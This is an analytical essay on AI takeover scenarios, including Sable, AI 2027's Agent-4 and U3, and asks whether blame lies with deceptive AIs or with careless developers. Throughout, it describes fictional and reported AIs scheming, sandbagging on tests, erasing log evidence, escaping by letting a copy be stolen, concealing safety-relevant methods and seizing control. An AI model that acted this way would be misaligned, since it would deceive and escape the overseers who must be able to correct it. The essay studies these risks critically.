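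Some readers find Galvanic too careless. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that real blunders will come sooner than Galvanic's, be more numerous and be "in some sense" stupider. They could have written about a more paranoid company that loses control of a much smarter AI much later, but they think that story would have been less realistic and harder to write. They also think that any company that keeps building smarter AIs without knowing how to align them will eventually slip up.

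These answers are compatible. A driver can be more careful than most people on the road and still go too fast for the ice.

Their remark that Galvanic's carelessness, like everyone else's, is "one of the weakest points in the story" is harder to interpret. They probably mean that this is where people could most easily have broken the chain of events, since they have just called it the proper place to intervene and go on to list what Galvanic could have done instead, such as not wiring so many chips together. On that reading, the remark doesn't contradict their claim that real companies would do worse, though out of context it could sound like an admission that the plot has a hole in it.

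Yudkowsky and Soares write that Galvanic "keeps going despite the warning signs", and that a paranoid enough company would have seen the signs and shut Sable down. This is in tension with the overnight run, which they constructed so that Sable gives almost nothing away. If Sable wins by outwitting sensible safeguards, its victory isn't evidence that developers are careless, and if it wins because Galvanic disregards warnings, the story doesn't show that an AI could beat a careful company. They would answer that a smart enough AI can get past any safeguards that people now know how to build. They argue for this elsewhere in the book, and the story can only illustrate it.

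Their admission that a careless company is easier to write partly concedes the sceptic's charge. But a plot element can be convenient for a writer and also realistic, like murder in a crime novel. In places, they also made Galvanic more careful than they thought it had to be, so that the story would seem plausible. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. They found this entirely believable, but expected readers to find such a sudden story less so. As an example of real events that no novelist would dare to invent, they mention that xAI launched a pornographic anime companion and won a defence contract while its most advanced chatbot was still identifying as Adolf Hitler.

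Kraus applies the plot-device criticism to the story's whole world. Hundreds of companies adopt Sable uncritically, governments have no meaningful AI regulations, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague. He finds this implausible in a world whose AIs can prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. He also says that Galvanic does no real safety testing. This conflicts with the story's account of honeypots and validated tricks, unless he means tests of the finished Sable before its release.

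His broader complaint has held up fairly well. AI did help prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but by then OpenAI had twice paused training, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had let in outside evaluators. The real world was more alert than Sable's, though only because another company had been attacked.

### More than one chance

Carelessness is less dangerous if developers get many chances to notice a problem. Clara Collier, who is worried about superintelligent AI, makes this point in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the magazine *Asterisk*. They argue that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence, because a failure would leave no survivors to learn from it. Collier thinks this makes failure nearly certain only if the first dangerous AI is so unlike earlier ones that studying them teaches us nothing about it. If AIs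 improve continuously, even quite fast, she argues, people can learn from flawed ones that are too weak to defeat humanity.

She also calls the authors' thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". They describe Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot persona that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, but not how well developers have since suppressed that kind of hostility. She says it had become extremely rare for ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users to encounter it.

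Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He is an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads. He argues that gradual progress lets people practise on easier problems but doesn't give them a second try at the one that could kill them. He compares a superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. What we have learned from building spacecraft would help us deflect it, but we would still get only one attempt.

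He adds that developers already see "a steady trickle of red flags" and that these aren't blatant enough to make most developers change course. He asks whether Collier expects later warnings to be much more frightening. If they aren't, extra time only gives people more warnings to get used to.

In a comment on his post, Collier conceded that she had overstated how much the book depends on an AI improving itself explosively. She still thought that Sable's story needs a sudden break, because in one night Sable acquires both the wish and the ability to escape. Another commenter objected that only the ability is new, since earlier AIs in the book had already thought about avoiding retraining. Collier said she would have accepted a book that claimed the chance of disaster was unacceptably high, but this one claims that every current plan must fail. She preferred *AI 2027*, where humanity fails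 for "pretty plausible, conditional, human reasons".

Later in the discussion she said that people had often dismissed worrying AI behaviour in ways that would be catastrophic if the AIs were much more powerful. She therefore isn't confident that real developers will be careful, though she doubts that careful ones would have to fail. Harms also moved a little towards her view. In a later note, *Max Harms's Shortform*, he wrote that he better understood the gradualists' hope when he imagined AIs that mostly accept correction by default, because slow and careful work might then make them accept it fully.

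Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the case for catastrophe much more completely. They see no reason to expect a sharp line between AIs too weak to resist control and AIs strong enough to destroy humanity. They point out that Microsoft is somewhere in between, because nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. They argue that AIs will pass through the same middle range, where developers can see them go wrong and correct them. They credit this process with making OpenAI's models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment.

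They also object to the idea that an AI that seems friendly might be hiding its aims. They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office means to poison everyone, which is logically possible but silly to believe without specific evidence. This is a fair warning against treating ordinary kindness as suspicious. But good behaviour is weaker evidence when developers have spent months retraining an AI whenever they caught it misbehaving, as they did with Clymer's U3.

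All these critics' arguments depend on developers using the opportunities that gradual progress gives them. Suppose a company will get ten warnings before its AI becomes too powerful to stop, and has a 20 percent chance of responding properly to each. If the responses are independent, the probability that it responds properly to at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Even a rather careless company would then probably be saved because it had so many opportunities.

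The answer changes if a company ignores each warning for the same reason. Suppose half of all companies respond to 40 percent of warnings and the other half never respond. The average is still 20 percent, but the chance that a randomly chosen company responds to at least one of its ten warnings falls to about 50 percent. The number of companies matters too. If four companies each had the more hopeful 89 percent chance, the chance that all four would respond to at least one warning would be only about 63 percent, which supports the authors' point about the most reckless company.

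### The warnings nobody remembers

It would help to know how often real organisations respond to true warnings. The shuttle accidents, the 737 MAX, Madoff and Ames don't show this, because they are all famous for ending badly. Suppose two industries each receive 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are true. Suppose also that every ignored true warning ends in disaster, and that no disaster comes without a warning.

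| | Careful industry | Careless industry |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings heeded | 90 | 10 |
| True warnings ignored | 10 | 90 |
| False warnings heeded | 300 | 50 |
| False warnings ignored | 600 | 850 |
| Share of disasters that followed an ignored warning | 100% | 100% |

A historian who studied only disasters would find an ignored warning behind every one in both industries, and could easily conclude that both were reckless. Counting the disasters wouldn't show which industry was careless either, because a careless industry that faced only 11 real dangers would have about ten disasters, as many as the careful industry has with 100. The historian also needs to know how many true warnings people heeded, and those are hard to find because when engineers replace a part in time, there is no accident to investigate. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they looked for a link between cold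 and damage only among the flights with damaged seals.

False warnings also make ignoring a warning look less careless. In the careful industry, someone who ignored a warning was right 600 times out of 610. But investigators of a disaster will find the one memo that was correct, and may never see the sixty similar memos about parts that held.

Warnings also look clearer once people know how things turned out. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this in a 1975 paper, reprinted in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In one test, people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. It could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement or a stalemate without one. Fischhoff told each of four groups that a different outcome had occurred and told a fifth group nothing about the outcome. He then asked all five groups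 how likely each outcome had been, given what they had read.

According to MediaCat's *I knew it all along*, people who had heard an outcome rated it about 11 percentage points more likely, on average, than people who hadn't. A few of those who had heard it called it the only possible result, but nobody else did. The effect appeared even when the reported outcome was false, so people weren't simply learning from history. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the account people thought were relevant.

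FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one later replication that succeeded, with 890 participants, and two that failed. But a newer experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found a gap of the same size. People gave the true outcome an average probability of 60.7 percent when asked to judge with hindsight and 49.5 percent when asked to ignore it. Those who judged with hindsight first lowered their estimates from 58.9 to 49.2 percent when told to set it aside.

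A rise from 49.5 to 60.7 percent multiplies the odds by about 1.6, so knowing the ending has about the same effect as a weak extra warning sign that nobody had at the time. This is a reason to judge Thiokol's managers a little more gently, but Roger Boisjoly's written warning dates from six months before the launch, so hindsight can't account for it. Documents from the time help historians avoid hindsight bias, but they help much less against a biased choice of cases.

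Yudkowsky described the Gurkha experiment years ago in his essay *Hindsight bias*. He and Soares also use successes as examples. In *Will there be warning shots?* they praise NASA for tracing the probable causes of the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts, and then landing on the moon in six of seven attempts. They praise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for investigating every crash exhaustively. But NASA later launched Challenger, and the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash, so someone choosing examples could make either organisation look careful or careless.

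The authors attribute the difference between NASA and AI companies more to knowledge than to character. NASA's engineers understood every part of their rocket, so they could work out what had gone wrong and fix it. When a model misbehaves, its developer mostly retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare. If that is right, even a conscientious AI company might learn little from the warnings it gets.

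It also makes real AI incidents hard to place in the table. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists, among other worrying cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4 that schemed, hid its abilities and tried to write self-spreading malware. Anthropic reported that the released version was roughly in line with other models. The company could count this as a warning heeded, but Yudkowsky and Soares would probably count it as ignored, because they think retraining hides such problems without curing them.

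False warnings can make people more likely to ignore true ones. *The Lemoine Effect* argues that every alarm about AI is raised too early, by the most easily alarmed person. Others rightly dismiss it, then keep dismissing it after the technology has improved. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. If the paper is right, developers could ignore a true warning out of habit, without wanting it to be false. But the same argument allows a false alarm to be treated as a sign that later alarms will be true and ignored.

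### What the storytellers want

Yudkowsky and Soares write that developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence "even in their own minds", but the two have incentives of their own. They wrote the book "to raise an alarm", and a story in which engineers noticed Sable's plan and shut it down would have served that purpose poorly. They also have reputations to protect. Collier complains that their conclusions haven't changed since 2008, although almost everything about how people build AI has. Clymer wanted readers to be able to picture a takeover, and a story that includes one makes that easier. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He therefore knows the industry from the inside, but he also has a reason to see his departure as justified.

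Their critics also have a stake in the question. Harms works for the authors' own institute, and Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, an AI company. They write that the company's critics say its work will destroy the world, and they would find it very inconvenient if that were true.

These motives are reasons to check each side's claims more carefully, but they don't make the claims false. Yudkowsky and Soares's claims are hardest to check where any outcome would support them. A company losing control of its AI would show that safeguards fail if the company had been careful, and that companies are reckless if it hadn't. But events could have disproved their prediction that real companies would blunder sooner and more stupidly than Galvanic. The prediction was right in one respect, since Galvanic had monitors watching Sable's reasoning during the run, while OpenAI had none watching its agents'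 reasoning in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. However, OpenAI did pause, which Galvanic never does.

Barnett and colleagues also wrote that the most plausible risks from AI are ones with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking. The attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of reward hacking, fits this claim well. But developers had known about reward hacking for years, and OpenAI still didn't stop the agents in time.

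## Whether the stories put the failure in the AI or in its makers

A story can contain careless developers without its ending depending on their carelessness. One way to find out what the ending depends on is to change one thing and ask whether the takeover still happens. One test has the developers weigh their evidence fairly but leaves the AI as it is, and the other changes only the AI, making it honest.

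### Changing one side at a time

Each change needs limits, because a large enough change would prevent any takeover. Fair-minded makers get no new evidence or extra time. They apply the same standard to good and bad news, consider warning signs together, and remember that a model with clean test results may be hiding something. They may still decide to take the risk. An honest AI keeps the aims it has in the story, but it answers questions truthfully and doesn't fake or conceal its work.

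The table gives a verdict on whether the takeover still happens.

| Story | Fair-minded makers, same AI | Same makers, honest AI |
|---|---|---|
| Galvanic and Sable | Probably | Probably not |
| Clymer's company and U3 | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Bostrom's researchers and their sandboxed system | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Cotra's Magma and Alex | Perhaps | Probably not |
| OpenBrain and Agent-4, race ending | Probably not | Probably not |
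| Karnofsky's racing companies | Probably not, if all of them were fair-minded | Perhaps |

These are judgements about fiction, and another reader could reasonably shift several of them by one step. The top and bottom rows are the clearest. Sable gives its engineers almost no evidence to consider, so fair-minded people would probably have run the same training the next morning. An honest Sable would have told them what it had been doing all night. In Karnofsky's story, people already know that AIs have committed serious crimes and still want to stay ahead, so honest AIs would have less to tell them.

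The researchers in Bostrom's and Cotra's stories have only clean test results, which either an honest model or a deceptive one could produce, so the ending would depend on how much risk the researchers were willing to take.

Because these are stories about deception, removing it was always likely to spoil the plot, so the right-hand column is weak evidence that most of the fault lies with the AIs. The two changes also differ in difficulty, since people sometimes manage to weigh evidence fairly, but nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI reliably honest.

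The AI takeover at OpenBrain seems to require both that the AI schemes and that its makers explain the signs away, so the blame can't be divided into separate shares. Suppose the AI schemes in half of all such projects, and the makers explain the signs away in 60 percent of those. Takeovers then happen in 30 percent of projects. Making every AI honest would prevent all of them, and so would making every developer fair-minded.

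### The same evidence and a different vote

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* comes close to testing what would happen if the makers were fair-minded. Agent-4 and the evidence against it are the same as in the race ending, but two of the ten committee members vote differently, so a 6–4 vote to continue becomes a 6–4 vote to slow down.

The ending is an imperfect test because the committee acts on "immense public pressure" as well as its own fears. A member who votes to slow down because the public is angry hasn't necessarily weighed the evidence any better than one who votes to continue because of DeepCent. But the ending shows what OpenBrain could have learned by following up the evidence it had.

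Instead of shutting Agent-4 down at once, OpenBrain locks the memory bank through which its half a million copies share their thoughts. The copies then have to send each other messages in English, which weaker models can read. Agent-4 has already told many lies, and its copies have to invent new ones to protect the old ones. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise and reduces groupthink. They catch the isolated copies contradicting one another and work out that Agent-4 had mostly solved the problem of reading a neural network's internal workings, and was hiding the method so it could make its successor loyal to itself.

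That finally persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut it down. According to a note in *AI 2027*, far less evidence would convince most people. So even in the ending where they stop in time, the leaders demand unusually strong proof of the conclusion they don't want.

OpenBrain next builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of about 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It is also misaligned, because its training is much like Agent-4's, but people can read its plans. Researchers compare its thoughts with the company's written principles to learn which kinds of training work, and by January 2028 they have an aligned model, Safer-2.

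The people who opposed a slowdown were right that it would let DeepCent catch up, which happens by December. By then, however, the President has forced five other American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which regains a lead by February. In arguing about China, the opponents had assumed that OpenBrain would not recover a lost lead.

China's leaders, meanwhile, suspect that their own model is misaligned. They want a remedy that won't slow DeepCent down, and hundreds of experts claim to have one. According to *AI 2027*, the leaders succumb to "wishful thinking" and choose a method that seems sound to everyone in the room, but it fails. When American diplomats later warn them about the new model, DeepCent-2, the Chinese leaders have older models test it, and it passes. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at China's data centres,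 but nothing comes of the conversation. DeepCent-2 then secretly betrays China to OpenBrain's AI in return for a share of outer space. In this ending, only the side that investigates its model, rather than hoping for the best, keeps control of it.

### How much of it was luck

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible. They then looked for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point. They say this outcome depends on optimistic technical assumptions, luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles", among other things, and they don't recommend it as a plan.

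OpenBrain is lucky to have any evidence, since AI 2027 says that scheming like Agent-4's could very plausibly go unnoticed. Agent-4 anticipated the test in which Agent-3 added noise to copies of Agent-4. It deliberately did badly on some unrelated tasks so that an improvement on alignment work wouldn't stand out, but it guessed wrong about which tasks the test would use for comparison.

The vote is also close. If each of ten members independently has a 40 percent chance of voting to slow down, at least six will do so about 17 percent of the time. If fairer weighing raises each member's chance to 60 percent, at least six will do so 63 percent of the time. A modest bias in each person can therefore greatly change how a committee votes, but even the fairer committee fails to reach a majority for slowing down more than a third of the time.

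Some executives and officials later consider using the AIs to seize power, though they don't describe it to themselves that way. One of them might think that the President is about to make the AIs loyal to himself, so somebody has to act first and work out the rest afterwards. Nobody goes through with it, partly out of decency and partly because they fear their allies or the AIs would betray them.

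OpenBrain takes its last big risk in April 2028 with Safer-4, which is much more intelligent than any human. AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe. Some staff beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. The committee in the race ending trusted Agent-5 in similar circumstances, but OpenBrain has better grounds here, because it could read Safer-2's thoughts and Safer-2 could check its successor. Still, the alignment team knows that if Safer-4 is misaligned, nobody will find out until it is too late. The decision looks wiser than it was because Safer-4 turns out to be trustworthy.

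### Would Agent-4 have allowed the vote?

A reader made the more basic objection online that Agent-4 had little reason to wait, since it ran OpenBrain's cybersecurity and had a good idea of what might happen to it. It could have planted a backdoor in the company's network, let a competitor steal a copy of it, or leaked damaging information about the people who wanted to stop it.

One of the authors replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, and that the committee might have locked the memory bank before Agent-4 heard about the decision. The reader pointed out that somebody would have had to plan, write and test the lock without Agent-4 noticing. The author answered that nobody playing Agent-4 in their war games had tried these strategies, perhaps for lack of imagination, and called the objection the best they had received.

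If the reader is right, the verdict on OpenBrain should change from "probably not" to "perhaps", because fair-minded makers might have been too late by October.

"What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?" (2026) is a variation on the story that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped to plan. In it, Agent-4 does fight back, OpenBrain has two strong American rivals (NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs), and the government is somewhat more competent.

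NeuroMorph behaves much better than OpenBrain. Its model Neuro-2 updates the software that dispenses drugs in a group of hospitals, and removes a rarely used safety check to make the software faster. Four patients die. The company's researchers read the model's records and find that it knew an overdose was possible but told nobody. NeuroMorph withdraws Neuro-2 and keeps investigating. It finds that detected cheating had recently fallen largely because the cheating had become subtler. OpenBrain never establishes whether the same is true of Agent-3. NeuroMorph then raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4 to 9 percent.

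At OpenBrain, Agent-4 expects people may catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. After a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs and draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House still decides it can't let an AI run if it is "more likely than not to be misaligned". OpenBrain's leaders had wanted much stronger proof.

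By then, shutting down Agent-4 in America isn't enough. From China it sends copies of itself around the world, and later it publishes its code everywhere it can. It tells foreign leaders that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen countries start using it, and together with China's AI it gains control of enough weapons to bargain with. Elara-3 negotiates a settlement in which humanity keeps the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe.

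In this story, American officials weigh ambiguous evidence sensibly and two misaligned AIs still end up with three quarters of space, which makes it the best case for putting the failure mainly in the AI. But the author set out to explore an Agent-4 that resists, so its success isn't evidence of how likely such resistance is. People also make many mistakes. Chinese experts rely on their own AI, already Agent-4's secret partner, to interpret the American results, and its explanation appeals to leaders who already believed that America wanted to dominate the world. OpenBrain had been devoting 3 percent of its computing power to safety, less than either of its rivals. The officials' good judgement in October came too late to undo what OpenBrain had built by September.

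### What a confession would change

Suppose Agent-4 had been honest. When asked in September what it was working on, it would have said that it planned to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. OpenBrain's leaders could dismiss probes as prone to false alarms, but a clear statement from the model would have been much harder to dismiss. They might have called it a glitch, but an honest Agent-4 would also have handed over its method for reading a network's workings, and the staff could have used that to check its claim.

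The rival would then have been a weaker excuse for continuing. In the earlier example with invented numbers, once OpenBrain knows that its own model is misaligned, continuing has an expected loss of 100, while pausing has an expected loss of 70 even if the rival is certain to win. Leaders who badly wanted to win would no longer have an argument for continuing.

The same reasoning applies to U3, whose makers had a longer lead and asked it about its aims. It is less clear how much fair weighing would have helped them. They had time for a two-month pause, but the company in Clymer's story shows no sign of having a method as good as OpenBrain's questioning of isolated copies, and it might have ended the pause as uncertain as it began.

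### Responsibility moves as the story goes on

The timing of these tests matters a great deal. In September and October 2027, OpenBrain's staff have true evidence about Agent-4. Besides the noise result and the probes, they have deliberately built misaligned models and found that the company's training doesn't reliably remove the misalignment and its checks don't reliably detect it. This doesn't prove that Agent-4 is scheming, but it makes Agent-4's good record weak evidence that it is aligned, and a committee that ignores this is making its own mistake.

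From November, Agent-5 decides what the committee sees and gives it false evidence that Agent-5 can be trusted. The committee would see the same evidence whether or not Agent-5 was loyal, so a fair-minded member should stay as suspicious as she was before. A colleague who explains away every warning doesn't change his mind either, so by this stage fairness alone makes no difference to what they believe.

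In December, Agent-5 holds back from an open coup because people could probably still "pull the plug". *AI 2027* calls this probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The committee can still stop Agent-5 for a few weeks, but it no longer has reliable evidence that would give it a reason to.

The other stories make this change at different points. Clymer's developers have real results until U3 takes over their computers in March 2026, while Galvanic loses sight of Sable within an hour. A reader who reads only the last chapters will therefore see helpless people and a very capable liar, and may blame only the AI.

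But people can be responsible for their own helplessness. We still blame a drunk driver who couldn't brake in time, because he was sober when he started drinking. OpenBrain had a sensible reason to give Agent-4 control of its cybersecurity, since Chinese spies were trying to steal its work and Agent-4 was its best hacker. But the leaders then learned from the safety team's memo that Agent-4 might be an enemy, and keeping it in that role was a worse decision than giving it the role in the first place.

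### Error, harm and blame

It is easy to confuse the questions of who judged badly, who caused the harm and who deserves the blame. In the race ending, the killer is Consensus-1, an AI that American and Chinese AIs designed in 2029 as part of a peace treaty. It releases biological weapons in 2030, more than two years after the committee's vote. Nobody on the committee wanted this or had heard of Consensus-1.

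The people at OpenBrain also deserve different amounts of blame. The researcher who sincerely told the committee that the evidence was inconclusive may have made a serious error and deserve only mild criticism. The chief executive, who pretended to be neutral, may have fully understood the danger. If so, he deserves more blame than the researcher, even though he made no error about Agent-4. The safety team judged correctly, though some of its members had presumably helped to train the model they were warning about.

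Someone can also be at fault without causing harm. If OpenBrain had no adequate reason to trust Safer-4, it was reckless to continue, even though the story ends well. We tend to forgive recklessness when no harm results, much as the subjects in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments forgave the mission manager who got lucky.

It is harder to say whether anyone can blame Agent-4. *AI 2027* takes no position on whether its AIs truly understand anything, and invites doubtful readers to take it as saying that they behave as if they do. As for where Agent-4's aims came from, OpenBrain's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and the small part concerned with honesty was reliable only for claims that could be checked. For the safer models, *AI 2027* suggests spending perhaps 40 percent of the training computation on alignment, instead of 1 percent.

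The second test imagines an honest Agent-4, which means supposing that OpenBrain had trained it differently, so the AI's dishonesty was partly its makers' doing. Nobody in the story knew the right training settings in 2027, so it would be too harsh to blame the company simply for choosing the wrong ones. OpenBrain is more clearly to blame for relying on a method whose results it couldn't check.

### Blaming the race

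OpenBrain's leaders could blame the race. Anyone in their position would have faced the same rival and deadline, and a leader who refused to continue would have lost their job or the company's lead.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has some sympathy with this view. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that he thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control under current race conditions. His reasons don't require anyone to be dishonest or foolish. He expects progress to be too fast, the systems too unfamiliar and their work too complex for people to understand.

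In July 2026, his group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario about how to avoid this and the plan that Decker was answering. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries bring at least 98.5 percent of the world's AI chips under joint inspection and raise a shared limit on how capable AIs may be. The pause for alignment research comes in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the most brilliant humans.

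Existing companies still train the models, but nobody has to take a company's word that a model is trustworthy. The AIs run in guarded data centres that they couldn't easily escape. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. As Astral Codex Ten explains, companies also have less reason to give up readable reasoning for speed, since safety now matters more to them than the race. OpenBrain had given it up by letting its models reason in a language that people couldn't follow.

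*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that under present conditions companies won't choose the safer path, because they "are going to choose what the market wants". The plan's remedy is to change those conditions and publish the evidence. *total research transparency would be nice* argues that outsiders could then object as soon as a company broke the spirit of a rule, and that researchers at competing companies would have both the knowledge and the motive to do so. Those researchers would be biased too, but toward finding faults in the results the company wanted to believe.

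In one example from *AI 2040*, researchers find a way for AIs to keep learning after release, which would be very valuable but would undermine safety arguments based on tests done beforehand. Chinese regulators think this is fine, while American regulators and outside assessors are alarmed, and they argue about it in public. At OpenBrain, a small committee that included the company's own leaders settled a similar disagreement in private.

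More openness may not change anyone's mind. In the discussion after the announcement, a commenter told the AI Futures Project that people who still weren't worried had already failed to learn from the available evidence, so he didn't see why more would help. He wanted to restrict the sharing of research instead. One author replied that this would probably make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety arguments. Kunda's work gives some support to both sides, since people can explain away ambiguous evidence more easily than strong evidence, and open research should produce more strong evidence.

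The plan also depends on good judgement more than its formal mechanisms suggest. The writers chose to have America make only good decisions, although they tried to make every other country behave realistically. The appendix on how the plan could fail describes cases where the monitoring works but people discount what it finds: regulators defer to companies, officials underestimate risks because they are biased towards their own success, and a leader persuades himself that it is time to break the limits.

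A later safeguard has the same weakness. *plan a by ai 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a passage in which lie detectors for humans make international agreements more stable, because anyone who cheats needs an excuse for refusing the test. Such a detector might expose a minister who was hiding a project, but it wouldn't expose one who had talked himself into believing that a dangerous model was safe.

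Individuals can still be at fault when the proposed fix is to change incentives. Speed cameras work by changing what drivers expect to happen, but drivers who speed are still at fault. The two endings of *AI 2027* also count against blaming the race alone, since both begin with the same rival two months behind and they differ because two people vote differently. The race made the bad decision easier to reach and defend, but the committee could still have decided otherwise.

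### When the model fools itself

Both tests may be too simple in treating the AI's dishonesty as separate from its makers' wishful thinking. Early in *AI 2027*, the alignment team wonders whether its model might sometimes lie to itself, as people do. An appendix describes how something similar might have happened to Agent-3, though *AI 2027* calls this account speculative.

Agent-3 starts out with a roughly ordinary idea of honesty. Training then rewards it for finishing difficult tasks, and the idea shifts wherever it gets in the way. A false statement stops counting as a lie if it is only a convenient turn of phrase, or if Agent-3 isn't sure it is false. Agent-3 may also reason that it is supposed to be helpful and harmless as well as honest, so it can lie when a task requires it. Agent-3 isn't plotting against anyone and doesn't understand how far it has drifted.

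Real models have shown behaviour like this. Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, and Järviniemi and colleagues described some of Mythos 5's arguments as motivated. If a model can mislead itself, sincerity isn't enough to make its answers reliable. The second test would have to give the makers an AI that was both honest and right about itself. Agent-4 wouldn't need much help to be right about itself, because it knows its aims differ from OpenBrain's, but a sincere Agent-3 might still have told the company that everything was fine.

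Agent-3 also fails at its job of keeping Agent-4 aligned, for much the same reasons as the human staff. It can't reliably tell success from failure, and the people in charge won't give up enough performance for safety. According to the appendix, the mood inside OpenBrain is optimistic, worriers are dismissed as "doomers", and training has implicitly taught Agent-3 to agree. That would explain why it repeated the staff's view when they asked about their methods.
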